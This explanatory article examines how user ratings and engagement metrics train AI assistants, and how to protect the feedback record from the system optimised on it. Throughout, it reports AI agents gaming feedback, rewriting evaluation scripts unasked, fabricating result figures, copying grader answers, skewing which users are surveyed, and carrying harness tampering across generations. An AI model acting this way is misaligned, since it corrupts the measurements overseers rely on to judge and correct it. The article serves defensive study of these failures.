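# Separating the measurement of user feedback from the AI system optimised on it

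## How a user's reaction becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn in part from the people who use them, and so do recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees next. When a person rates an answer, clicks on a video or comes back the next day, the developer records the event as a sign of how well the system served that person. These signs are *user feedback*. Feedback is *explicit* when the user gives it to express a judgement, as with a thumbs-up or a star rating. It is *implicit* when the developer infers the judgement from something the user did for another reason, such as clicking or returning. The developer calculates numbers from many such events, trains the system on them and uses them to help decide which version to release. A number that summarises behaviour, such as clicks, time spent or the share of users who return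 daily, is an *engagement metric*. If the system can affect how its feedback is recorded, sampled or added up, these numbers can improve even though the system serves its users no better.

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular generative AI products and found that 32 asked users for explicit feedback, most often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Other products rely more on implicit feedback. According to a course by Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model on signs such as whether a programmer kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

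### One reaction, six stages

Turning a user's reaction into a change in the system takes six stages: the user responds, the software captures the event, a server stores it, someone selects a sample, a program calculates a metric, and the metric changes the system. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI, in enough detail to follow a single reaction most of the way.

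Meta AI users can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues class the heart as implicit feedback, but it is explicit by the definition above, since a person who presses a heart means something by it. It is less certain what they mean, since many users give the heart as a friendly way to end the conversation.

The app then has to record the press as an event and note which message it belongs to. The design of the buttons affects what gets recorded. Frik and colleagues found that people have trouble finding feedback buttons that appear only after a long press or when the cursor hovers over the answer, and that products almost always invite complaints but invite praise much less often. When they tested designs with eBay users, people disagreed about whether the thumbs under an answer referred to that answer or to the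 whole feature. An accurate record of the press can therefore still mislead the developer about the user's judgement.

Meta stores the data as a label on each response, 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. A satisfied user and an angry user who both pressed nothing leave the same record.

The Meta team then sampled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and the label. They raised the share of hearted messages to 10%, roughly a hundred times the natural rate, because a model trained on the raw proportions would have very few hearts to learn from. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the data are biased against caution. Filtering out such cases helped only marginally, and the team did no major filtering.

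From the records the team calculated two different things. One is the plain rate of hearts,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $y_i$ is 1 if the user gave a heart to the response to prompt $i$. The other is a prediction. The team trained a language model, which they call P[Love], to estimate the probability that a given response would receive a heart. They needed it because training involves scoring a great many responses that no user ever sees.

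### Two ways for the metric to change the system

The direct way to train on a user's reaction is reinforcement learning. The system takes an action, and the training process assigns it a number, the *reward*. Training then adjusts the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that actions with high reward become more likely. For a chat assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next message. At Meta, the policy generated four responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and training used the best one to update the policy. Hearts were one of three objectives. The team weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and trained three versions with P[Love] weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

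The other way is through the developer's decision about what to release, which is usually informed by an *A/B test*. The developer randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares a metric between the groups. Because the assignment is random, a gap too large to be chance must come from the versions themselves. Han and colleagues ran such a test on their three models with about a million prompts each. The version trained without hearts received about 1,000 hearts per million. The version with weight 0.1 received about 1,097, and the version with weight 0.3 about 1,280.

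The smaller of these gains is 97 hearts in a million records. Han and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 3 times in 100. But their calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though they assigned users, not prompts, to the versions. Users who like giving hearts give several, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A fault that added a hundred false hearts to one group's log would have looked like the same improvement.

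A developer who A/B tests several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting among whole models, much as the training run selected within sets of four responses. Nobody adjusts the model during the test, but over enough releases this selection favours systems that do well on the metric, by whatever means. The pressure is weaker than in training because there are few candidates, each takes days or weeks to test, and a person can overrule the result, though they may not. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it runs small A/B tests before a release, measuring thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and that its update of 25 April had also added thumbs data as a training reward. Users found the updated model obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew it. According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model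 slightly off, but good user ratings in the A/B tests persuaded the company to go ahead.

In practice the two routes overlap. Across ten earlier models, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the P[Love] score and the change in hearts in live tests. They recommend using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would do worse. The same predictor then serves as both a reward and a release check, so a flaw in the heart data affects the system through both. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, the developers judged their models of user signals too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning and kept them only to help rank candidate responses. That presumably reduces the optimisation pressure, but user signals still help to decide which responses the next model learns from.

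### The assumption that feedback is secure

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward the system observes always matches the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. It is reasonable in many settings. A program learning chess has no move that alters the recorded result, and robotics engineers often keep the computers that calculate the reward out of the robot's physical reach.

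Kumar and colleagues contrast this with an automated personal assistant that occasionally asks its user how satisfied he or she is. The assistant acts by doing things like moving the mouse cursor or sending text to an application, and the rating form is itself an application on the same screen. Suppose the assistant enlarges the text to make a document easier to read, and this makes part of the satisfaction survey harder to notice. The action was part of the task, but it also changed the feedback, without the assistant intending to. If ratings happen to go up afterwards, training will make the action more frequent, because training relies only on the ratings. The user is also part of the environment, so the assistant can change later ratings by changing the user.

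Their formal version shows where the assumption breaks. At time $t$ the world is in state $S_t$, and the assistant takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$, for instance a request to rate that action. The true feedback is

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$$

where $\delta$ is the feedback function that the designer chose. What reaches the assistant is

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

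and $c$ is a *corruption function*, which stands for everything that can happen to the feedback on its way. Feedback is secure if $c$ always returns $D_{t+1}$ unchanged. If it does not, the result depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state of the world after the action, and the action helped to bring that state about. There is then a path from action to observed rating that bypasses the true rating. Training increases $\tilde{D}$, and it rewards actions that work through the bypass as readily as actions that please the user. Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world with such a bypass, in which some of the agents they describe did learn to use it.

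Developers may mostly train on past logs, which a system cannot alter. Kumar and colleagues count this as a way of securing the feedback, but they expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the system influence its feedback again. Cursor describes such a cycle, in which each version of the model produces records used to train the next. Software on the programmer's machine turns interactions into signals, data pipelines carry them into training, and a new version can go live every five hours.

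### Exploiting a metric and tampering with it

A system can score highly without providing good service in two ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. It can exploit a metric that was a poor measure of service to begin with, which is gaming, or it can interfere with the process that produces the metric, which is tampering. Kumar and colleagues explain the difference using two assumptions about feedback. Feedback is *accurate* if what the designer asks for represents what the designer wants, and *secure* if it arrives as given. Gaming takes advantage of feedback that is already inaccurate, whereas tampering makes it insecure.

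Meta's heart-trained models are a clear example of models exploiting a feedback signal. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. As the weight on hearts increased, the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Nothing in the account suggests that the hearts were recorded falsely, since real people pressed them, for whatever mixture of reasons. The responses had also become more cheerful, and the A/B test cannot separate the effect of cheerfulness from that of the farewells.

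*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a *reward process* that includes the program that calculates the reward and the mechanism that collects data for it. Interfering with the sensors, logs or data collection is *measurement tampering*, while interfering with the calculation is *reward-function tampering*. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, but adds that measurement tampering can be viewed as a subset of "specification gaming", which means meeting a stated goal in an unintended way. That classification is defensible, but it doesn't help anyone choose a remedy, because protecting the logs better doesn't fix a badly chosen metric.

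In 2021 Everitt and colleagues thought that most existing systems lacked the capability for serious tampering. Milder forms may require very little capability. According to AI Beat (2026), Cursor's model learned to emit deliberately broken tool calls (garbled instructions to the software it was operating) on hard tasks, because Cursor had been filtering malformed outputs out of its training data. This is a borderline case of tampering, since the model didn't break into anything and the filter worked as programmed. Still, the model influenced the measurement, because its own output determined which of its failures entered the sample.

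An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. An assistant holds 10,000 conversations a day, and 6,000 of them satisfy the user. Suppose for now that every user leaves a rating and that, at the start, the ratings are honest, so that the developer's dashboard shows 60%. The figure could rise to 70% in any of these ways:

| What happens | Satisfied users | Ratings counted | Good ratings counted | Reported rate |
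|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant serves 1,000 more users well | 7,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| The assistant changes 1,000 bad ratings to good | 6,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| The assistant keeps 1,429 bad ratings out of the sample | 6,000 | 8,571 | 6,000 | 70% |
| The assistant alters the program so that it adds ten points | 6,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 70% |
| Warm farewells lead 1,000 dissatisfied users to press thumbs-up | 6,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |

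The developer cannot distinguish these cases using only the reported rate. *Separation* is an arrangement in which the optimised system cannot collect, alter, select or calculate the feedback used to judge it. It would stop the assistant from changing ratings, dropping some from the sample or altering the program. It would not prevent the farewells, because users really did press the button and their presses were counted correctly. Meta's team found that giving hearts a lower weight kept the farewells in check, and proposed that in future a heart should count only where the helpfulness score is also high. Both remedies change what the system is optimised for and do not depend on who records the feedback.

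## Protecting the record and the calculation of the metric

A developer who wants to keep an assistant away from its own ratings has to know where the assistant could interfere. Everitt and colleagues organise the possibilities around the *reward function*, the program that takes in data and returns the number that training increases. A system can tamper with this function or with the data going into it.

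They show the difference in a small simulated world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each $\theta$ is a stored setting of either $+1$ or $-1$. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the settings should be $+1$ and $-1$. At the start they are wrong and reward rocks instead. A visit to the simulated user corrects them, but the agent can also flip either setting itself by standing on a certain square. An agent that simply maximises reward sets both to $+1$ and collects rocks and diamonds alike. It has not touched the formula, only two numbers that the formula uses. In another version the reward depends on what a camera shows, and the agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to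 the lens. A perfectly sound calculation then returns a false result.

Developers often train the reward function on people's feedback, as Meta trained P[Love] on hearts. A system can then interfere with the training data. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering* and class it as a form of reward-function tampering because it ultimately changes the function. Their definition also covers an agent that walks around the user to avoid a correction.

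Gipiškis and colleagues instead classify tampering by where it happens, and their catalogue counts any interference with data collection as measurement tampering. The two schemes mostly agree, but they differ on data used to train a reward function. Suppose a false heart gets into Meta's log. If a program only counts hearts, both schemes treat the heart as corrupted input. If the Meta team trains P[Love] on the log, the heart changes the reward function, so Everitt and colleagues would class it with edits to the code, while the catalogue would still class it as measurement tampering. The location of the tampering is the better guide to choosing a barrier, since the same access controls on the log prevent both kinds. But the effect matters when assessing the damage, because a false heart in a count distorts one figure, whereas false hearts in training data can shift the scores of many responses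 that no user ever rated.

Gipiškis and colleagues consider measurement tampering especially relevant to physical systems such as robots, and reward tampering especially relevant to software such as coding assistants. User feedback doesn't fit this pattern well, because a chat assistant is software, but the part of its reward most exposed to tampering may well be the record of what users did.

How a developer can check for interference also depends on where it occurs. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can run a reward function on any input. A developer can therefore give the metric program an invented log with 6,000 good ratings out of 10,000 and see whether it returns 60%. The path from the user to the log is harder to test because its input is an event in the world. The developer would have to ask people to press specified buttons at specified times, then check whether those presses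 appear in the data.

### Capturing the event

When ratings are collected, an AI system could invent one or block a real one. A collector that the system cannot write to guards against this. When a user presses a rating button, the app's own code records the press and sends it to a server that accepts entries only from that code. The server can also attach a random single-use token to every response it displays and accept one rating per token. It then rejects an invented rating for a response that nobody saw, because the rating has no valid token.

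Suppressed ratings are harder to notice, since a lost thumbs-down leaves the same record as no rating at all. If the app numbers its events in order, a gap in the numbers shows that an event was lost between the app and the server, but numbering can't detect a rating the user was unable to give because something else on the screen covered the button.

The collector will also accept a rating if the assistant clicks the button. The personal assistant that Kumar and colleagues describe moves the cursor on the screen that shows the rating form. If it clicked the thumbs-up, the server would receive a correctly numbered event with a valid code from the right app, and file permissions would not prevent this. If an assistant operates the user's computer, the developer therefore has to keep the form out of its reach, for example by asking for the rating on the user's phone. Even then, the result depends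 on which users the developer asks.

### Storing it

Once a rating is in storage, the danger is a later edit or deletion. An *append-only* log accepts new records but no changes to old ones. A *tamper-evident* log makes changes detectable, usually by chaining the records together with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that is practically impossible to obtain from a different input. For the $i$-th record $r_i$, the log stores

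$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

so each string depends on the record and on the string before it. If someone changes an old thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, a recalculation from that record onwards gives different strings from the stored ones. The check works only if the developer keeps a copy of the latest string somewhere the system cannot write. Otherwise whoever edits the record can recalculate the rest of the chain as well, and everything will match again. Nor does the chain bring back the original rating. For that the developer needs a backup, under the same protection.

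Users ask developers to delete their data, so logs must have a way to remove some records. An AI system that could trigger deletions could use them to get rid of bad ratings.

A more basic limitation is that a tamper-evident log protects a record only once it arrives, so it would preserve a figure that was already false. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a change to an agent's code in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it.

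### Calculating the metric

A metric program contains many small settings that affect the result, such as how long a user may stay away and still count as returning. Changing one of them can raise the score more than thousands of false ratings would. To guard against this, the operator can run the calculation as a separate process, under an account and keys that the optimised system does not hold, using a copy of the code that the system cannot change.

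Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested a barrier of this kind on agents that write machine-learning code. Each agent had to raise a model's test score on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images or judging the sentiment of sentences. Its working folder also held the evaluation script, the program that calculated the score, so the agent could either improve the model or rewrite the script. It could also let the model train on the test data, which Atinafu and Cohen call *leakage*. They compared four sets of permissions, using scripted attacks that tried both exploits as well as agents whose prompt asked only for a better score. For each set of permissions and each of two language models, they ran 120 scripted and 240 unscripted runs. Both models gave the same rates:

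| Permissions | Scripted attacks on the evaluator that succeeded | Scripted leakage that succeeded | Unscripted runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data closed to training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking the evaluator eliminated successful evaluator tampering. An agent could still edit the script in its folder, but Atinafu and Cohen ignored that copy and calculated the score from a clean one held outside the folder. This design guaranteed that result as long as nothing reached the clean copy, and they excluded escapes through the operating system from the experiment.

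The 50% figure is more informative, because nobody had asked these agents to touch the evaluator. However, Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so the figure may include clumsy edits as well as purposeful ones, although the reported scores did tend to exceed the true ones. The figure also pools two agent designs in equal numbers, so it could mean that every agent tampers half the time, or that one design always does and the other never does. The language models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, were small and already old by 2026, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a current agent would tamper.

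Locking the evaluator raised the median running time by roughly 25–31% with the unscripted agents, while the full set of protections added only about 2% with a control agent that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of evaluation that active agents trigger, each with its own checks. A server that calculates a rating metric once a day would not have these extra rounds, so the added time for user feedback is probably closer to 2%.

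In the control runs with everything open, the reported and reference scores disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, even though the agent had edited nothing. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these inconclusive. A developer who calculates a metric in two separate systems should expect some disagreements even without tampering, and should look for an edit before calling one tampering.

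Locking the evaluator did not, however, stop the scripted leakage attacks, which succeeded every time until the researchers also denied access to the test data. The unscripted agents made no recorded attempt at leakage under any of the four sets of permissions. But the logging could miss a file read by a secondary process, so the agents may have made attempts that were not recorded.

A system that cannot change its grading may still be able to read the grading criteria. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to draw a picture for a competition and left a clue in the files that led to the judges' hidden scoring criteria. Of nine current agents, three never read the criteria and three read them every time. An assistant graded on user feedback could likewise tailor its responses to the criteria if it knew them, without altering any records, so read permissions need as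 much thought as write permissions.

### How much the barriers add up

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared several barriers using thirteen larger models, among them OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks included searching service logs and speeding up programs. In the ordinary set-up, files that helped the grader lay near the agent's inputs, as test files do in some public benchmarks. On average the models exploited the evaluation in 6.5% of runs. Thaman then added four protections, separately and together. None of them involved user ratings, but each has a rough counterpart in a feedback system:

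| Protection | Exploit rate | Counterpart for user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Random names or codes that must carry through the agent's files | 5.2% | Single-use codes at capture |
| Checks that the agent really carried out each step | 4.4% | Integrity checks on stored records |
| Grader's helper files out of reach | 4.1% | Limits on what the system can read |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, strict format checks, protected files | 3.8% | Separate calculation |
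| All four | 0.8% | |

The models completed about as many tasks with the protections as without them, 82.8% against 83.2%. If each protection had removed its share of exploits independently of the others, the four together would have left an exploit rate of about 1.3%. The observed rate was somewhat lower, at 0.8%, which fits Thaman's view that the protections cover different exploits. The best single protection still left more than half the exploits. It also combined three changes, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from moving the grader outside.

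A small change is sometimes enough to stop a model from cheating, as one of Thaman's examples shows. In a log-searching task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader and copied them out. When the folder containing that file was removed, the same model solved the task honestly. Presumably o3 could do the task all along and had copied the answers because that was easier.

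That may not hold when the work is hard. Thaman also gave the models versions of the tasks that took more effort to do honestly but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The exploit rate rose for all thirteen models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the smaller rise could be chance. A barrier that performs well in an easy test may therefore face more attempts to cheat in use. Satisfying users is hard, and some will never give an honest answer a thumbs-up.

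### Keeping the grader independent

Since most users don't leave ratings, a developer may ask a language model to read conversations and judge how well they went. If the assistant grades its own conversations, it can raise its score without changing any logs or code.

Thaman describes a similar case in which an agent built on DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report how well the model performed. The agent read the program that checked submissions and saw that it only checked for performance figures in the right format, so it made up plausible figures and handed in an empty model file. The submission passed, but Thaman caught it by recalculating the figures on data the agent had not seen. In the benchmark's speed tasks, the score depends only on the grader's own timing, and the times an agent reports are used only as a consistency check.

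The same rule for a chat assistant would require a grader that runs separately and reads the conversation from the protected log, so the assistant cannot edit the transcript first. A second copy of the assistant under another account would meet that requirement, but it would probably miss the same errors the assistant misses. A different model trained on different data gives more independence. A check against facts outside the conversation, such as whether the booking exists or whether the code runs, gives more still.

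Even a separate grader has to read what the assistant wrote. Phan and colleagues note that the reliability of a language-model grader depends on its ability, the quality of its criteria and its resistance to *prompt injection*, which is text that the grader mistakes for an instruction. They also mention a training run that Anthropic rolled back. The agents had learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to add many disclaimers because an honesty reward favoured them. Neither habit required access to the grader. The agents' ordinary output scored well for the wrong reasons, so moving the grader to a more secure machine would not have helped.

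### Tampering that later versions inherit

Atinafu and Cohen started every run from fresh files, so any edits to the evaluator disappeared when the run ended. But developers usually build each version of a product on the last, so if a system helps write the code that measures it, one bad change to that code could affect every later version.

Wang and colleagues looked for this in *self-improving agents*, which repeatedly rewrite their own *harness*, the software around a language model that runs it, tests it and keeps its records. In each iteration, the agent proposes changes, tests the result and keeps the variants that do well. The researchers took published records from four such systems and from ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness. They had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, examine every iteration for changes that compromised how the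 system ran or how it evaluated, selected, recorded or passed on its results.

Luna flagged at least one such change in 18.3% of iterations for a system called AFlow, 29.6% for ScientistOne, 63.1% for DGM, 73.6% for HyperAgents and 84.6% for ADAS. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code. In DGM, 30% of the findings, or about 50, concerned recording, the part of the software that logs results and tracks the system's state.

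To see whether the changes lasted, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent in each run and counted the findings it still carried. The final best agents averaged 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some findings dated from the first ten iterations and survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow's best agents averaged 0.3, but its runs were short, so it is hard to say whether its design resists tampering or the tampering had less time to accumulate.

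These rates depend on the judgement of one model, Luna. Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy by planting bad edits in real code changes, each with a harmless counterpart at the same location. Luna found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. An iteration can contain many edits. If one contained ten harmless edits and Luna misjudged each independently with a probability of 6.3%, Luna would flag that clean iteration about 48% of the time. Ordinary edits probably look less suspicious than the planted controls, so the true figure may be much lower. The researchers also checked a sample of the real findings by hand. Still, the gap between AFlow and ADAS is more convincing than either rate alone.

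Their definition of tampering is also broad. It covers records with the wrong source attached and results with a required part missing, whether or not the agent gained anything. Some findings may be sloppy programming that survived because it did not lower the score, while others may have survived because they raised it. The data do not distinguish the two cases, and in both, anyone relying on the metric has an incorrect record.

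For a developer who lets an AI system work on measurement code, the finding about ancestry matters more than the percentages, because reviewing each new change will not uncover an edit made forty versions ago. The review has to either start from a version that someone has good reason to trust or cover the whole history. Automated review helps but misses a good deal. The most sensitive auditor that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT 5.6 Sol, found 86.7% of the planted edits. Running it on the test set cost about $244, compared with $8 for Luna.

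### Separation is only as good as the permissions

These experiments show that coding and research agents with write access to their own evaluation sometimes change it without being asked to. All of them used tasks with a test score. They did not examine whether any deployed assistant or recommender system has falsified its own users' ratings, so they provide no evidence either way.

Denison and colleagues reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) that language models trained in settings that rewarded simpler gaming could go on to tamper with their reward. Gipiškis and colleagues list this progression as a separate risk source and say it might begin with sycophancy, a chat assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users. The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, since the agents in *RewardHackingAgents* edited their evaluators without the experimenters first training them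 on simpler gaming.

A separate measurement system helps only while the AI system cannot access it, and an assistant with broad tool access may have routes that nobody planned. It might find an administrator's key in a settings file, or work through another program that has wider rights than its own. The developer may even grant the access deliberately. For example, a company that uses its assistant to maintain its analytics software has given the assistant permission to edit the metric. The developer therefore has to trace everything the assistant can reach, including through other software and other agents, rather than rely on a diagram that shows the measurement system as separate.

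Telling the system not to tamper with the record or the metric is a weak substitute for protecting them. Phan and colleagues measured how often agents took a planted opportunity to cheat, and the overall score for the nine current agents ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%. Adding a line such as "Don't cheat!" to the prompt could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably stop it, and one agent cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. In another test, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

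Hiding the measurement system is not much safer. On the same tasks, the earlier models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and acted on fewer of those they found. This year's assistant may notice a loose permission that last year's missed. Phan and colleagues report that OpenAI agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI itself named reward gaming as a contributing factor.

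Separation can also remove a deterrent to tampering. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent which shares its sensors with the reward function loses useful information if it corrupts them. If the reward function has its own sensors, the agent can corrupt those without losing any information it uses. The same could apply to an assistant that uses its conversation logs to remember what a user likes. If the metric is calculated from those logs, falsifying them would also make the assistant worse at its job. A separate ratings database lacks this deterrent, so only access controls protect it.

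Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for training methods that would give the agent no benefit from tampering. Defences around the reward process are still worth having for present systems. In Thaman's tests, they removed most of the exploits with almost no loss of completed work, and the models that got past them needed only a small gap in the protection.

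## Choosing which users are asked

An assistant that decides when the rating form appears can influence whose ratings reach the log. It can therefore raise its score even if the log and the calculation are protected, every user answers honestly, and the developer counts every answer correctly.

The assistant in the earlier example holds 10,000 conversations a day and satisfies the user in 6,000 of them. Assume for now that everyone who sees the form fills it in. If the developer shows the form in a random 5% of conversations, 500 people see it. About 300 of them are satisfied, so the dashboard shows about 60%. If the assistant instead triggers the form itself, in 8% of the satisfied conversations and 1% of the dissatisfied ones, 520 people see it. Of these, 480 are satisfied, so the dashboard shows 92%. The number of replies is almost the same in both cases, so the developer can't detect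 the problem from it.

If $q$ is the share of satisfied users, and the assistant asks satisfied users with probability $a_s$ and dissatisfied ones with probability $a_d$, then

$$\frac{\text{good ratings}}{\text{bad ratings}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a_s}{a_d}$$

In the example this is $1.5 \times 8 = 12$, or twelve good ratings for every bad one. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an assistant that asks very few people can distort the rate as much as one that asks many.

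The assistant can learn to ask mostly satisfied users without planning to. Suppose it sometimes shows the feedback form after a user types "thanks" and sometimes after a user types "that's wrong". If training rewards the average rating, the first habit is rewarded more and becomes more frequent, as the farewells did at Meta. A recommender system could do the same by placing its survey after videos that people watched to the end.

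The timing of feedback requests can also be used to skew the results. Someone who asks how to fill in a tax form can't tell whether the advice was right until much later, so a rating requested immediately mostly reflects how convincing the answer sounded.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about their experience with an assistant, and the same people also rated the assistant directly. Their ratings were much more lenient than their interview answers, and the two were only weakly correlated. Software scored the interview answers, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Even so, a system that could choose between the two kinds of question could change its score without changing its service.

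### Drawing the sample independently

A separate component should decide whom to ask. It should draw from all conversations that users start, because an assistant could keep failed conversations off a list of completed ones by never completing them. If the component makes the draw before the conversation begins, nothing the assistant says can affect the choice. It should then ask every chosen user in the same words after the same delay, and record each draw so that an auditor, or an outside researcher with access, can check it. Developers can pick a holdout group with the same kind of draw, withholding a change from those users to estimate its effect.

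The assistant must not learn which users have been randomly chosen to give feedback. Otherwise it could take more care over their conversations, and even a random sample would not reflect the service users typically receive.

A developer may also have good reasons to ask unevenly, for example to learn more about a new feature that few people use. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this. If user $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of being asked, the developer counts that user's answer $1/\pi_i$ times:

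$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one. In the example, each satisfied user stands for 12.5 conversations and each dissatisfied one for 100. The weighted totals are $480/0.08 = 6{,}000$ and $40/0.01 = 4{,}000$, which restores 60%. The correction costs some precision. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, against about 2 for the plain random sample of nearly the same size, because the result depends heavily on 40 people who count a hundred times each.

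The method needs the true probabilities, and the developer can't work them out afterwards. Calculating that 1% of dissatisfied users saw the form would require knowing how many users were dissatisfied, which is what the developer is trying to estimate. The probabilities have to come from the rule that triggered the form, and a probability supplied by the assistant is no more trustworthy than a rating it gives itself. If the developer believed that the assistant had asked 2% of dissatisfied users rather than 1%, the weighted total of bad ratings would be 2,000 and the estimate 75%.

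Weighting cannot correct for users who have no chance of being asked. Suppose the assistant never asks 1,000 of the 4,000 dissatisfied users and asks 1% of the other 3,000. The 30 who answer stand for 3,000, and the estimate is 6,000 satisfied users out of 9,000, or 67%. Nobody in the sample can be given more weight to represent the missing 1,000. This problem arises in practice because a common type of trigger, "show the form if the user seems happy", always shows the form to some users and never to others.

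As a partial check, the developer can add up the weights, which should total roughly the known number of conversations. In the last two examples they add up to 8,000 and 9,000 instead of 10,000. Chance alone would shift the total by 600 or 700 on an ordinary day, so the developer might need several days' figures to establish a shortfall. Even then, the developer would learn only that some users were missing or wrongly weighted, not how satisfied they were.

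### When most users don't answer

The example so far assumes that everyone who is asked answers. If instead 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users answer, the random sample of 500 produces 30 good ratings and 40 bad ones, so 43% of the ratings are good.

| Who chooses the users | Who answers | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Everyone | 300 | 200 | 60% |
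| The assistant | Everyone | 480 | 40 | 92% |
| Random draw | 10% of satisfied, 20% of dissatisfied | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| The assistant | 10% of satisfied, 20% of dissatisfied | 48 | 8 | 86% |

Random selection makes the list of invitations representative, but it can't make the replies representative. Weighting the replies by the probability of being asked doesn't fix this, because the developer asked everyone with the same probability. The weights would have to be based on the probability of answering, which depends on satisfaction, and the developer doesn't know how satisfied the silent users are. Because 430 of the 500 didn't reply, the number of satisfied users could be anywhere from 30 (6%) to 460 (92%), based on the replies alone.

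Most conversations with AI systems contain no explicit feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat gave a thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained feedback in the user's own messages. Inferring sentiment from messages, as the Cider Chat study did, covers many more users than thumbs ratings do. But people often write again because an answer needs fixing and have less reason to when it was fine, so the inferred sentiment probably overrepresents complaints.

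The people who do answer differ from other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when the product was six months old. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Among the 78 who had given no feedback in the interface, the most common reason was not knowing they could, which about a third chose. The sample did not represent ChatGPT's users even then, but the pattern is plausible and would leave newcomers underrepresented in the feedback.

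Sharma and colleagues found a similar lack of awareness when they interviewed 16 people about using chat assistants. Several inexperienced users did not know that feedback was possible or said that ChatGPT had never asked for it. Experienced users described typing the request again, starting a new chat, switching to another assistant or finishing the job themselves. Many of these dissatisfied people would have left no rating.

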